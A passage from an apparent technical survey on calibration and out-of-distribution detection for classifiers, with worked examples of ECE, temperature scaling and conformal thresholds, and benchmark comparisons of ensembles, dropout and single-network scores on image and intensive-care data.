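| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | did not converge |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

DDU did worse than softmax entropy in every test, and slightly worse than chance on the driving scenes. DUQ failed to train on CIFAR-100, which Postels and colleagues attribute to noisy centroids when there are many classes with few images each. In their driving results, SNGP scored 0.853 and softmax entropy 0.854, which doesn't support their conclusion that SNGP was the only single-pass method to beat softmax entropy consistently.

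Postels and colleagues attribute DDU's poor results to its use of feature density, which does not depend on the prediction. The features contain information irrelevant to whether the predicted class is correct, so a rainy street may be far from the training data in feature space even though the network still labels most of its pixels correctly. SNGP derives its uncertainty from the predicted probabilities, which may explain why it did better.

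This criticism matters less for OOD detection. A detector meant to report changed conditions should flag the rainy street, but this test penalizes it for doing so when the predicted labels are correct. Postels and colleagues found that the same single-pass methods were competitive at detecting OOD images. An engineer could reasonably use DDU to flag unfamiliar scenes, but shouldn't use its score to decide which individual predictions to trust.

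Postels and colleagues use "calibration" to mean the ability to separate correct predictions from incorrect ones, because most of these methods don't output probabilities that could be compared with observed frequencies. This ability depends only on the order of the uncertainty scores, so halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though halving well-calibrated probabilities would stop them from matching the observed frequencies.

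## What calibration does and does not guarantee off distribution

A classifier is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of its predictions at 80% confidence are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. The probability on the left is an average over a distribution of inputs, normally the one that supplied the test set. Calibration therefore belongs to a classifier and a distribution together. The same classifier can be calibrated on daytime photos and badly overconfident on photos taken at night.

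### Measuring calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one groups the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions.

| Confidence | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
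| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.06.

Errors within a bin can cancel, even in the middle bin, where accuracy matches confidence. Its 30 predictions might consist of 15 bright photos, all classified correctly, and 15 dark ones with an accuracy of 0.6. If the classifier is then used only on dark photos like these, its predictions at 80% confidence will be right only 60% of the time. ECE can also be low when predictions are uninformative. If half of all photos show cats, a classifier that gives every photo a 0.5 probability of "cat" has an ECE of zero, yet it can't tell a cat from a dog or an ostrich. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) warns that it can be substantially biased when the bins are fixed. For these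 reasons, researchers often report the Brier score alongside ECE.

### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of 2017 were overconfident even on in-distribution data. On CIFAR-100, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for a five-layer network. They attribute this overconfidence to the fact that a network can keep reducing its training loss by becoming more confident, even after it classifies nearly every training example correctly.

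Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every logit by a single number T before the softmax. With two classes whose logits differ by 4, the confidence is 0.98 at T = 1 and 0.88 at T = 2. The predicted class stays the same, so accuracy does too. The user picks the T that maximizes the likelihood of held-out labelled examples, which takes a fraction of a second and doesn't change the network's weights. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer network to 1.3% and that of the small network to 2.0%.

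Fitting the temperature T requires labels, so users fit it on in-distribution data. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test sets all come from the same distribution. An engineer with labelled examples of an unfamiliar condition could fit T to them, but that would not help with conditions nobody had thought to collect examples of.

### Ranking inputs and acting on a score

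Scores don't need to be calibrated to rank inputs from familiar to unfamiliar, because applying any strictly increasing function to them leaves AUROC the same. The table shows the squares of the five scores from the earlier AUROC example.

| Input | Score | Squared score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar A | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Familiar B | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Familiar C | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Unfamiliar D | 0.5 | 0.25 |
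| Unfamiliar E | 0.9 | 0.81 |

Both columns rank the inputs in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 5/6. However, a fixed threshold of 0.4 catches both unfamiliar inputs and raises one false alarm with the original scores. With the squared scores, it catches only E and raises no false alarms.

Temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence when there are more than two classes. With two classes the ranking stays the same, because confidence depends only on the difference between the two logits. With three classes, suppose the top logit leads the others by 2 and 2 for one image, and by 1.2 and 10 for another. At T = 1 the confidences are 0.79 and 0.77, but at T = 2 they are 0.58 and 0.64, so the second image now has the higher confidence. Temperature scaling can therefore slightly raise or lower a detector's AUROC.

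The scale of a confidence score matters when someone uses the score to weigh costs. Suppose a human check of a prediction costs $1 and an uncaught mistake costs $20. Accepting a prediction has an expected cost of $20 times its probability of being wrong, so the system should ask for a check whenever the confidence is below 0.95. If the network reports 0.97 on predictions that are right only 90% of the time, the system will accept them at an apparent expected cost of $0.60 each, when the actual expected cost is $2. Recalibration fixes this for in-distribution inputs, and labelled data can confirm the fix.

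### Two classifiers that differ only off distribution

No amount of in-distribution data can show whether a probability is right on an unfamiliar input. To see why, suppose every training input is a number x between 0 and 1, and the true log-odds of "cat" there are 4x − 2. Two classifiers compute these logits:

f(x) = 4x − 2

g(x) = 4x − 2 − 8 max(0, x − 1)

They differ by one ReLU unit, which stays inactive on the whole training range.

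| x | Probability of "cat" from f | Probability of "cat" from g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.002 |

Both classifiers are perfectly calibrated for x between 0 and 1. They have the same accuracy, ECE and fitted temperature on every validation set from that range. At x = 3 they predict opposite classes with near certainty, so at least one of them is badly wrong, and no one can tell which from the validation data.

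An ensemble containing both f and g would reveal the problem, since its mutual information at x = 3 is about 0.99 bits. This is an argument for using sampled uncertainty rather than recalibration. But the training data does not ensure that an ensemble will contain both functions, and an ensemble of several copies of f would pass the same validation tests.

Calibration measurements carry over to a new distribution under some conditions. For covariate shift, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* lists two conditions, that labels relate to inputs in the same way and that the old distribution covers every input the new one can produce. One can then reweight the old data. Suppose night photos make up 5% of the validation set and 50% of the photos in use. Each night photo then gets a weight of 10 and each day photo a weight of about 0.53. If accuracy is 95% by day and 70% at night, the estimate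 falls from 93.75% to 82.5%, which is correct for the new mix. If the validation set has no night photos, there is nothing to reweight, as with the twin classifiers at x = 3.

### Inputs with no correct label

For an input from a new class, none of the known labels is correct. If confidence means the probability of being right, a cat-versus-dog classifier shown an ostrich is calibrated only if its confidence is 0. With two classes, softmax confidence can't go below 0.5, so the prediction isn't calibrated even when the probability is split evenly, which may be the most cautious prediction available.

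A classifier's calibration on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs depends on their proportions. Suppose a calibrated classifier with no ostrich class gives 0.9 confidence to 900 photos of cats and dogs and gets 810 right. If it also gives 0.9 to 100 photos of ostriches, its accuracy at that confidence drops to 81%. With 900 ostriches, it would drop to 45%. The classifier can't determine these proportions from an image. Adding an "unknown" class would give each ostrich a correct label, but the classifier's probabilities would still be calibrated only for a particular mix of inputs.

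### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured how calibration changes as distribution shift increases. They applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets at five levels of severity, making 80 shifted versions of each. They also rotated and translated MNIST digits, and used news articles, bacterial DNA and 37 million records of online advertisements. They simulated shift in the advertising data by replacing categorical features with random values.

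Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the shift grew. The table gives the median and upper-quartile ECE across the shifted test sets. The ensembles had ten members, and last-layer dropout applies dropout only right before the output layer.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Advertisements, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
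| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.100 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 |

Temperature scaling still helped on corrupted images, but less as the corruption became severe. On the advertising data, it made calibration worse than not rescaling at all. Ensembles performed best on the heavily corrupted images, and five members gave most of the benefit of ten. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that ensembles seem to perform best across most metrics. The ECE results are more mixed, since dropout was slightly better at the CIFAR-10 median and clearly better on the advertising data, where the ensemble was no better than an ordinary network. The MNIST results were misleading,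 because the factorised Gaussian approximation did best there under shift but was hard to get working on larger problems.

Ovadia and colleagues had no labels to check predictions against for entirely unfamiliar inputs, so they compared the distributions of confidence and entropy. Of the methods tested, temperature scaling gave CIFAR-10 networks the highest entropy on images of house numbers, although ensembles were much better calibrated on heavily corrupted images. This is possible because a temperature above 1 raises the entropy of every prediction, including those on familiar images. In the DNA test, which mixed 10 known classes of bacteria with 60 unknown ones, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

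### What later work changed

The networks in that benchmark are now old, and newer ones err in a different direction. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones on ImageNet and found that the newer ones were underconfident on familiar images. ConvNeXt, for example, had an ECE of 0.094 at 86.2% accuracy, compared with 0.038 at 81.8% for an older vision transformer. The newer networks' calibration improved on harder images. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

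This improvement isn't evidence that the newer networks recognise unfamiliar images. Shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence, which partly offsets an underconfident network's original error. Suppose a network is 86% accurate with an average confidence of 77%, and corruption lowers these to 60% and 59%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 1. Temperature scaling would remove the gap on clean images by raising confidence, but if it also raised confidence on corrupted images by 9 points, the gap there would grow to 8. Hekler and colleagues observed a similar effect with a network called EVA. Temperature scaling increased its ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest levels of corruption.

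*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite images, found that temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not improve calibration on cloudy ones. At a moderate level of cloud, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Replacing the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud, but tripled the ECE on clear images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

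Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied calibration under shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospital scanners, new stains for tissue samples and wildlife cameras in new places. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Ensembles improved calibration on familiar data and under shift. Scaling each member's temperature before averaging the predictions worked better under shift than scaling the average, though often worse on familiar data.

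For single networks, the most effective step was to add unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set, about a tenth as many as the familiar images. This helped under shift even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. The textures may make the fitted correction more cautious everywhere, since adding them often worsened calibration on familiar images. Adding them also tended to make ensembles worse. Roschewitz and colleagues got their most robust calibration, both on familiar data and under shift, by fine-tuning large pretrained networks, calibrating each one and then averaging their predictions.

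It is also unclear whether an ensemble's benefit comes from disagreement between its members. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) reports that one larger network can match an ensemble's uncertainty estimates on OOD data, and that diversity among the members contributes little. Ovadia and colleagues had doubled the width of their CIFAR-10 networks and seen no improvement under medium or heavy shift. The two results may be compatible, since the wider networks were also no more accurate on those images, and Abe and colleagues report that performance on OOD data is closely tied to performance on familiar data.

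### Can epistemic uncertainty be calibrated?

Ordinary calibration tests the averaged prediction and ignores how much the sampled networks disagree. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this limitation with a model that predicts from X-rays whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose the model gives a large group of scans a probability of 50%. Every scan in the group may be truly ambiguous, or half the patients may clearly need a cast and half clearly not need one, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one label per scan, half the labels are "cast" in both cases, so the data can't show which case is true.

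A second, independent doctor's label for each scan would distinguish ambiguous scans from clear ones. If every scan is ambiguous, the two doctors agree half the time. If every scan is clear, they always agree. The variance of the true probabilities within the group is the probability that both doctors say "cast" minus the square of the probability that a given doctor does. This is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in the ambiguous case and 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 in the clear one. Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if the spread of probabilities it predicts matches the spread of true probabilities among the inputs that receive that prediction. They acknowledge that second labels don't exist for outcomes that happen only once, such as whether a patient recovers.

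Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a condition that can be tested with one label per input. Among all inputs with the same set of sampled predictions, the variance of those predictions should equal their average squared distance from the true frequency. Suppose two networks give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 for "cat", with a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.04. If 70% of the inputs that get this pair are cats, the average squared distance from 0.7 is also 0.04, so the condition holds. If the networks had instead given 0.8 and 0.6 to the same inputs, both quantities would be 0.01, and the condition would still hold. The condition tests whether the mean is right for each set of predictions, but it doesn't constrain how much the networks disagree, so a model can satisfy it even if its networks always agree.

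*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compares uncertainty scores directly with the error that a better model could avoid. This error, called regret, is the model's expected loss on an input minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction. Suppose 80% of annotators label a photo "cat" and 20% "dog", and the model predicts an even split. Its expected log loss is 1 bit. The best possible prediction, 80% "cat" and 20% "dog", has an expected log loss of 0.72 bits, so the regret is 0.28 bits. For an exact Bayesian model, mutual information is the expected value of this regret, so regret is a natural standard for judging mutual information.

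The experiments covered fourteen methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, last-layer Laplace, SNGP and DDU. The data included CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images; eight smaller image collections in areas such as microscopy; and photos of faces with several guesses of each person's age. One ranking ordered the methods by how well their epistemic scores picked out inputs with high regret, and other rankings used OOD detection and other common tests. The table shows the rank correlation between the regret ranking and each of the others, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

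| Data | OOD detection | Choosing what to label next | Rejecting likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 (similar images), 0.04 (dissimilar) | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Smaller collections, median | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| Ages of faces | 0.64 (similar images), 0.47 (dissimilar) | −0.08 | 0.92 |

Two runs of the regret test ranked the methods almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93, so chance differences between training runs don't explain the weak agreement on CIFAR-10H. The theory predicts a difference because the ideal score for OOD detection, the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), doesn't involve the labels, whereas regret depends on how far the model's prediction is from the true label probabilities. A network can predict correctly on a rare input and poorly on a common one. A good result on an OOD benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a method estimates epistemic uncertainty well, and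 a method that estimates regret well may still detect OOD inputs poorly.

These numbers depend on the setup. Paplhám and colleagues tested only one architecture per dataset, and on CIFAR-10H the correlation with OOD detection rose to between 0.22 and 0.53 under other loss functions. They also measured regret only on familiar images. They could hardly measure it on new classes, because asking fifty people whether an ostrich is a cat or a dog would not produce a true distribution to compare with.

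### Conformal thresholds

There is a guarantee about false alarms that needs no calibrated probabilities. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start from any score S that is meant to be higher for unfamiliar inputs, and from n held-out familiar inputs that played no part in training it. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of held-out inputs with a score of at least S(x)) / (n + 1)

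The detector flags x if p(x) is at most α. If x comes from the same distribution as the held-out inputs, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores, so the chance of a false alarm is at most α. This bound requires only that the inputs be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. With 99 held-out inputs and α = 0.05, the detector flags x when at most four of them score at least as high as x. Squaring the scores, as in the five-input example, would not change any decision.

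The guarantee holds on average over possible held-out sets, but each user has only one. With 99 held-out inputs, about one user in ten will get a threshold with a real false alarm rate above 8%. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of held-out sets, such as 90%, but they detect fewer outliers. A larger held-out set also reduces the problem.

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, a 5% false alarm rate can still mean that nearly all alarms are false. Users can instead limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this is difficult because all the p-values depend on the same held-out set. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to control this rate, still controls it on average. But to flag just one of 1,000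 inputs with a false discovery rate of 10%, the procedure needs a p-value of at most 0.0001, which is impossible with fewer than 9,999 held-out inputs.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) shows that unnoticed outliers in the held-out set usually make the detector too cautious. If five of the 99 held-out inputs are outliers with very high scores, any new input that scores below all five has a p-value of at least 0.06, so the detector won't flag it at α = 0.05.

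The guarantee does not ensure that the detector will catch unfamiliar inputs. Random scores satisfy it, and they flag about 5% of familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike. If unfamiliar inputs tend to score as more familiar than the training data, as scaled-up noise does when the score is an ordinary ReLU network's confidence, the detector will catch fewer than 5% of them. The classifiers f and g both have this fault. Their confidence never exceeds 88% on the training range, but both are over 99% confident at x = 3, where they predict contradictory labels. A conformal threshold on either classifier's confidence would therefore accept that input.

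## How well sampled uncertainty detects unfamiliar inputs in tests

Sampling improves detection on real images modestly and unevenly. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 uncertainty methods on photographs. An ensemble of ten networks distinguished ImageNet photos from clearly different images with an AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.779 for a single network. On unfamiliar images that looked more like ImageNet, the ensemble scored 0.783 and the single network 0.777. How to interpret these scores depends on the images used in the test.

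### How a test is built

The tester trains a classifier on one dataset and uses that dataset's test images as the familiar inputs. The unfamiliar inputs come from other public datasets whose classes were not in the training data. The detector scores both groups, and the tester computes the AUROC from those scores.

Many image studies take their datasets from the OpenOOD benchmark. New methods still use it. For example, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* takes comparison figures from its leaderboard. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) divides the unfamiliar images into near sets, which should be hard to detect, and far sets, which should be easy.

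| Familiar images | Near sets | Far sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST digits, SVHN house numbers, Textures, Places365 scenes |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

The datasets need cleaning before testing. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene images because they overlapped with CIFAR classes. For tuning, they set aside unfamiliar images from classes that don't appear in the test. Some earlier studies tuned their detectors on the test images themselves, which makes the results too optimistic.

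The near and far labels do not have one fixed definition. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version, defined near sets as containing only new classes and far sets as also having an obvious change of appearance. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, so it is hard to say which other images are close to it in meaning. Version 1.5 therefore grouped the ImageNet sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so "far" partly means that a set was easy for those detectors.

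The choice of images can matter more than the choice of method. *Hybrid Energy Based Model in the Feature Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports results for softmax confidence on the ImageNet version of the first benchmark.

| Unfamiliar images | Group in the first version | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Far | 0.898 |
| iNaturalist | Near | 0.885 |
| OpenImage-O | Near | 0.850 |
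| Textures | Far | 0.825 |
| Species | Near | 0.752 |
| ImageNet-O | Near | 0.287 |

The average score on the near datasets is 0.69 with ImageNet-O and 0.83 without it. ImageNet-O images were selected because a standard classifier labelled them with high confidence, so a score far below chance reflects the selection as much as the detector. iNaturalist is grouped with the near datasets here, but version 1.5 classifies it as far.

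Using artificial unfamiliar images can also make the task easy. Ancell, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty*, trained Bayesian networks to estimate the brightness of a spot in small synthetic images. They made unfamiliar images by adding uncharacteristic noise or overlaying pictures from another dataset. The spread in predictions across sampled weights detected these about as well as the discriminator of a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. The result is favourable, but the images were simple and the corruption was conspicuous.

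### The 2026 comparison on ImageNet

For the ImageNet tests, Hofman, Damke and colleagues adapted a pretrained ResNet-50 to each method. Their near sets were SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from classes easily confused with ImageNet's, and NINCO, with 5,879 images checked by hand. Their far sets were iNaturalist and Textures. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of AUROC over three runs.

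| Method | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 ± 0.002 | 0.779 ± 0.003 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.773 ± 0.003 | 0.780 ± 0.003 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.785 ± 0.006 | 0.821 ± 0.005 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 ± 0.001 | 0.820 ± 0.002 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 ± 0.001 | 0.828 ± 0.001 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.806 ± 0.001 | 0.827 ± 0.001 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.735 ± 0.002 | 0.743 ± 0.005 |
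| Posterior network | 0.547 ± 0.021 | 0.564 ± 0.012 |

Dropout, with 100 passes per image, did no better than the single network. The Laplace approximation and the ensemble were practically tied.

Credal methods represent uncertainty with a set of probability distributions. The credal wrapper finds the lowest and highest probability that any of the ten networks gives to each class, and its set contains every distribution within those ranges. Its score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. With two classes, if two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.55, the entropy ranges from 0.08 to 0.99 bits, so the score is 0.91.

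The wrapper uses the same trained networks as the deep ensemble. On the near sets, changing the formula improved results by 0.017, almost three times the improvement from the single network to the ensemble's mutual information.

The last two methods in the table are evidential. They train one network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities, without sampling weights. For K classes, the network produces numbers α₁, …, α_K, and its epistemic uncertainty is K divided by their sum. With ten classes, the uncertainty is 1 if every α is 1, and 0.1 if they add up to 100. Both methods did worse than the single network. A third evidential method, NatPN, scored 0.256 on near images and 0.220 on far ones on CIFAR-10, which means it usually gave unfamiliar images lower uncertainty than images from the training classes.

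This comparison may underrate deep ensembles, because all ten ImageNet members started from the same pretrained weights and could differ only through randomness in further training. On CIFAR-10, where the members had different starting weights, the ensemble scored 0.901 on near images, against 0.872 for a single network. On far images the ensemble scored 0.928 and the single network 0.912, a gap about as large as the single network's standard deviation between runs (0.014).

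The ensemble's scores on individual sets also don't consistently match the near and far labels. Its AUROC was 0.849 on NINCO, a near set, but only 0.825 on Textures and 0.815 on iNaturalist, far sets that are supposed to be easier. Its near average is lower than its far average only because it scored 0.717 on SSB-hard.

### Which measure of disagreement works best

Mutual information is one measure of disagreement. The Brier version instead averages the squared distance between each network's probabilities and the mean prediction. The zero-one version measures only disagreement over the choice of class. It takes each network's probability for its own top class, subtracts the probability that network gives to the ensemble's chosen class, and averages the differences across networks.

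| Probabilities of "cat" | Mutual information | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.55 | 0.24 bits | 0.097 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.07 bits | 0.045 | 0.1 |

In the first row, both networks predict "cat", so the zero-one measure does not reflect the large difference in their confidence. It assigns more uncertainty to the second pair, while the other two measures assign more to the first.

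Hofman and colleagues (2025) compared the three measures on ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three runs.

| Unfamiliar images | Method | Mutual information | Brier | Zero-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 0.829 | 0.822 | 0.702 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ensemble | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| CIFAR-100 | Laplace | 0.845 | 0.836 | 0.808 |
| Places365 | Dropout | 0.837 | 0.828 | 0.714 |
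| Places365 | Ensemble | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| Places365 | Laplace | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.825 |
| SVHN | Dropout | 0.835 | 0.830 | 0.701 |
| SVHN | Ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| SVHN | Laplace | 0.865 | 0.856 | 0.826 |

Mutual information came first in every row, but led the Brier measure by at most 0.013. The standard deviation between runs was at most 0.007. The zero-one measure did much worse, because sampled networks often agree on the most likely class even for unfamiliar images.

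The *probly* benchmark found the same order for nearly every method and dataset. The gap between mutual information and the Brier measure was larger on ImageNet, where the ensemble's AUROCs on NINCO were 0.849 and 0.787 respectively. Some researchers worked on both studies, so the agreement isn't fully independent.

The two studies also show that the spread between runs is a poor measure of a result's reliability. Both trained ResNet-18 ensembles on CIFAR-10 and used mutual information to detect house numbers, but the AUROC was 0.872 ± 0.005 in the 2025 study and 0.948 ± 0.004 in the 2026 study. Repeating runs with one training recipe can't show how much the recipe affects the result, and here it evidently mattered more than the choice between dropout, Laplace and an ensemble.

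### Scores that need no sampling

A single network offers other scores besides softmax confidence. One is the energy, which uses the size of the logits:

energy = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Logits of 4.6 and 0 give an energy of −4.61, while logits of −20 and −24.6 give 19.99. The softmax confidence is 0.99 in both cases, but the second input's higher energy indicates that it fits both classes poorly. The nearest-neighbour score measures the distance from an input's features to those of a nearby training example, usually the k-th nearest.

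The table shows AUROCs from OpenOOD v1.5, with a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. ASH discards most of the activations in a late layer before computing the score.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
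| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |

No score is best on every benchmark. ASH was the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour score did well on CIFAR-10 but did worse than softmax confidence on ImageNet's near-out-of-distribution sets.

OpenOOD's main results don't include deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout, so a comparison with sampling has to use results from different studies. OpenOOD and *probly* both used a ResNet-18 and the same four far sets for CIFAR-10. On these sets, nearest neighbours reached 0.930 with one network, as good as the ten-network ensemble's 0.928 and better than dropout's 0.894. The credal wrapper reached 0.952, so ten networks can still be worth having if the score uses them well.

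The same comparison on ImageNet would be misleading, so energy's score of 0.895 doesn't show that it beats an ensemble, which scored 0.820. The single network in *probly* scored 0.779 on far images, whereas softmax confidence scored 0.852 in OpenOOD. OpenOOD's additional far set doesn't explain this gap, since the 2023 results for softmax confidence on iNaturalist and Textures alone average 0.855. The networks themselves probably differ in how well they support detection.

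### Do ensembles gain from disagreement or from being better models?

An ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, so it may detect unfamiliar images better because it is a better classifier. Abe and colleagues argue for this explanation, partly because they found a link between performance on familiar and OOD data. They also found that ensemble diversity, by every measure they used, correlated closely with how much a single larger network improved on a smaller one. Disagreement among members may therefore indicate the inputs on which any better model would help.

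*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reached a related conclusion for convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. It proposes that ensemble members are separate detectors that make different mistakes, and rejects the idea that they reliably disagree more on images further from the training data. Suppose three networks give an unfamiliar image uncertainty scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, and a familiar one 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2. The first network ranks the pair wrongly, but the averages of 0.57 and 0.2 rank it correctly, without using the spread of the scores. In the paper's tests, averaging the members' energies gave even better detection.

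*A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives a third explanation, attributing the gain on near images to higher confidence on familiar images, with little change on unfamiliar ones. Averaging probabilities can't raise confidence by itself, because the confidence of an averaged prediction never exceeds the members' average confidence. The members would have to be more confident, on average, than the single network they were compared with.

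The 2026 results partly support the sceptics. On ImageNet's near images, temperature scaling a single network gave an AUROC of 0.788, slightly above the ensemble's. On far images it gave 0.803, improving on the baseline by more than half as much as the ensemble did. But on CIFAR-10's near images, temperature scaling gained only 0.002, while the ensemble gained 0.029. The benchmark didn't include a larger single network, so it can't show whether disagreement within the ensemble produced that gain.

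Training the ensemble members to be more diverse didn't help. DARE is meant to make members disagree on unfamiliar inputs by pushing their weights to be as large as possible while still fitting the training data. It scored 0.879 on CIFAR-10's near images and 0.914 on far ones, both below the ordinary ensemble. Improving a single network can also bring gains of similar size. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, training with AugMix, which mixes distorted copies of each image, raised the AUROC of softmax confidence on ImageNet by about 0.015 for both near and far images.

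Mutual information still requires some disagreement between models. When ten CIFAR-10 classifiers shared every layer except the last, their AUROC was 0.502, no better than chance. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) creates disagreement more directly from one trained network. The method randomly changes the weights of a hidden layer, then refits the next layer by least squares so that its output on familiar examples stays nearly the same. Repeating this gives an ensemble whose members agree on familiar data but may differ elsewhere.

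Whether the members' predictions differ on a new input depends on whether the correction also works for that input. The refitted layer can cancel the change in the input's hidden features if that change is a weighted combination of the changes seen on familiar examples. Quint acknowledges that an OOD input can therefore still produce low disagreement. The method takes much less computation and storage to build than a deep ensemble, but each prediction still requires running the layers that differ for every member.

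### A failure on hospital records

Results on photo benchmarks are weak evidence of how well detection works on hospital patients. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) tested detection on two American collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU, which contained 21,139 and 38,072 stays after selection. The task was to predict from the first 48 hours of a stay whether the patient would die in hospital. Each stay had 588 features, consisting of six statistics, such as the mean and maximum, computed over seven time windows for each of 14 measurements.

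Most of the models predicted deaths about equally well. On MIMIC-III, the AUROC was 0.847 for a single network, 0.849 for dropout and 0.847 for an ensemble, but only 0.628 for the factorised Gaussian approximation. Ulmer and colleagues also tried Gaussian processes, but these couldn't handle the full dataset and didn't reach useful solutions on parts of it.

In the first detection test, Ulmer and colleagues imitated faulty data by multiplying one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 throughout the test set. They repeated this for 100 features. A useful detector should perform better as the factor grows, but most of the neural networks performed worse. Their AUROC fell far below 0.5, whether the score was softmax confidence, entropy, standard deviation or mutual information. Dropout, ordinary ensembles and bootstrapped ensembles all failed in this way.

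This would be expected if the networks become confident and make similar predictions far from the data. The exceptions were the anchored ensemble, the factorised Gaussian and two simple models of the input data. The anchored ensemble pulls each member towards different random weights, which keeps the members diverse but slightly reduces accuracy. The factorised Gaussian's success is less useful, because Ulmer and colleagues suspect its diversity came from fitting the data poorly.

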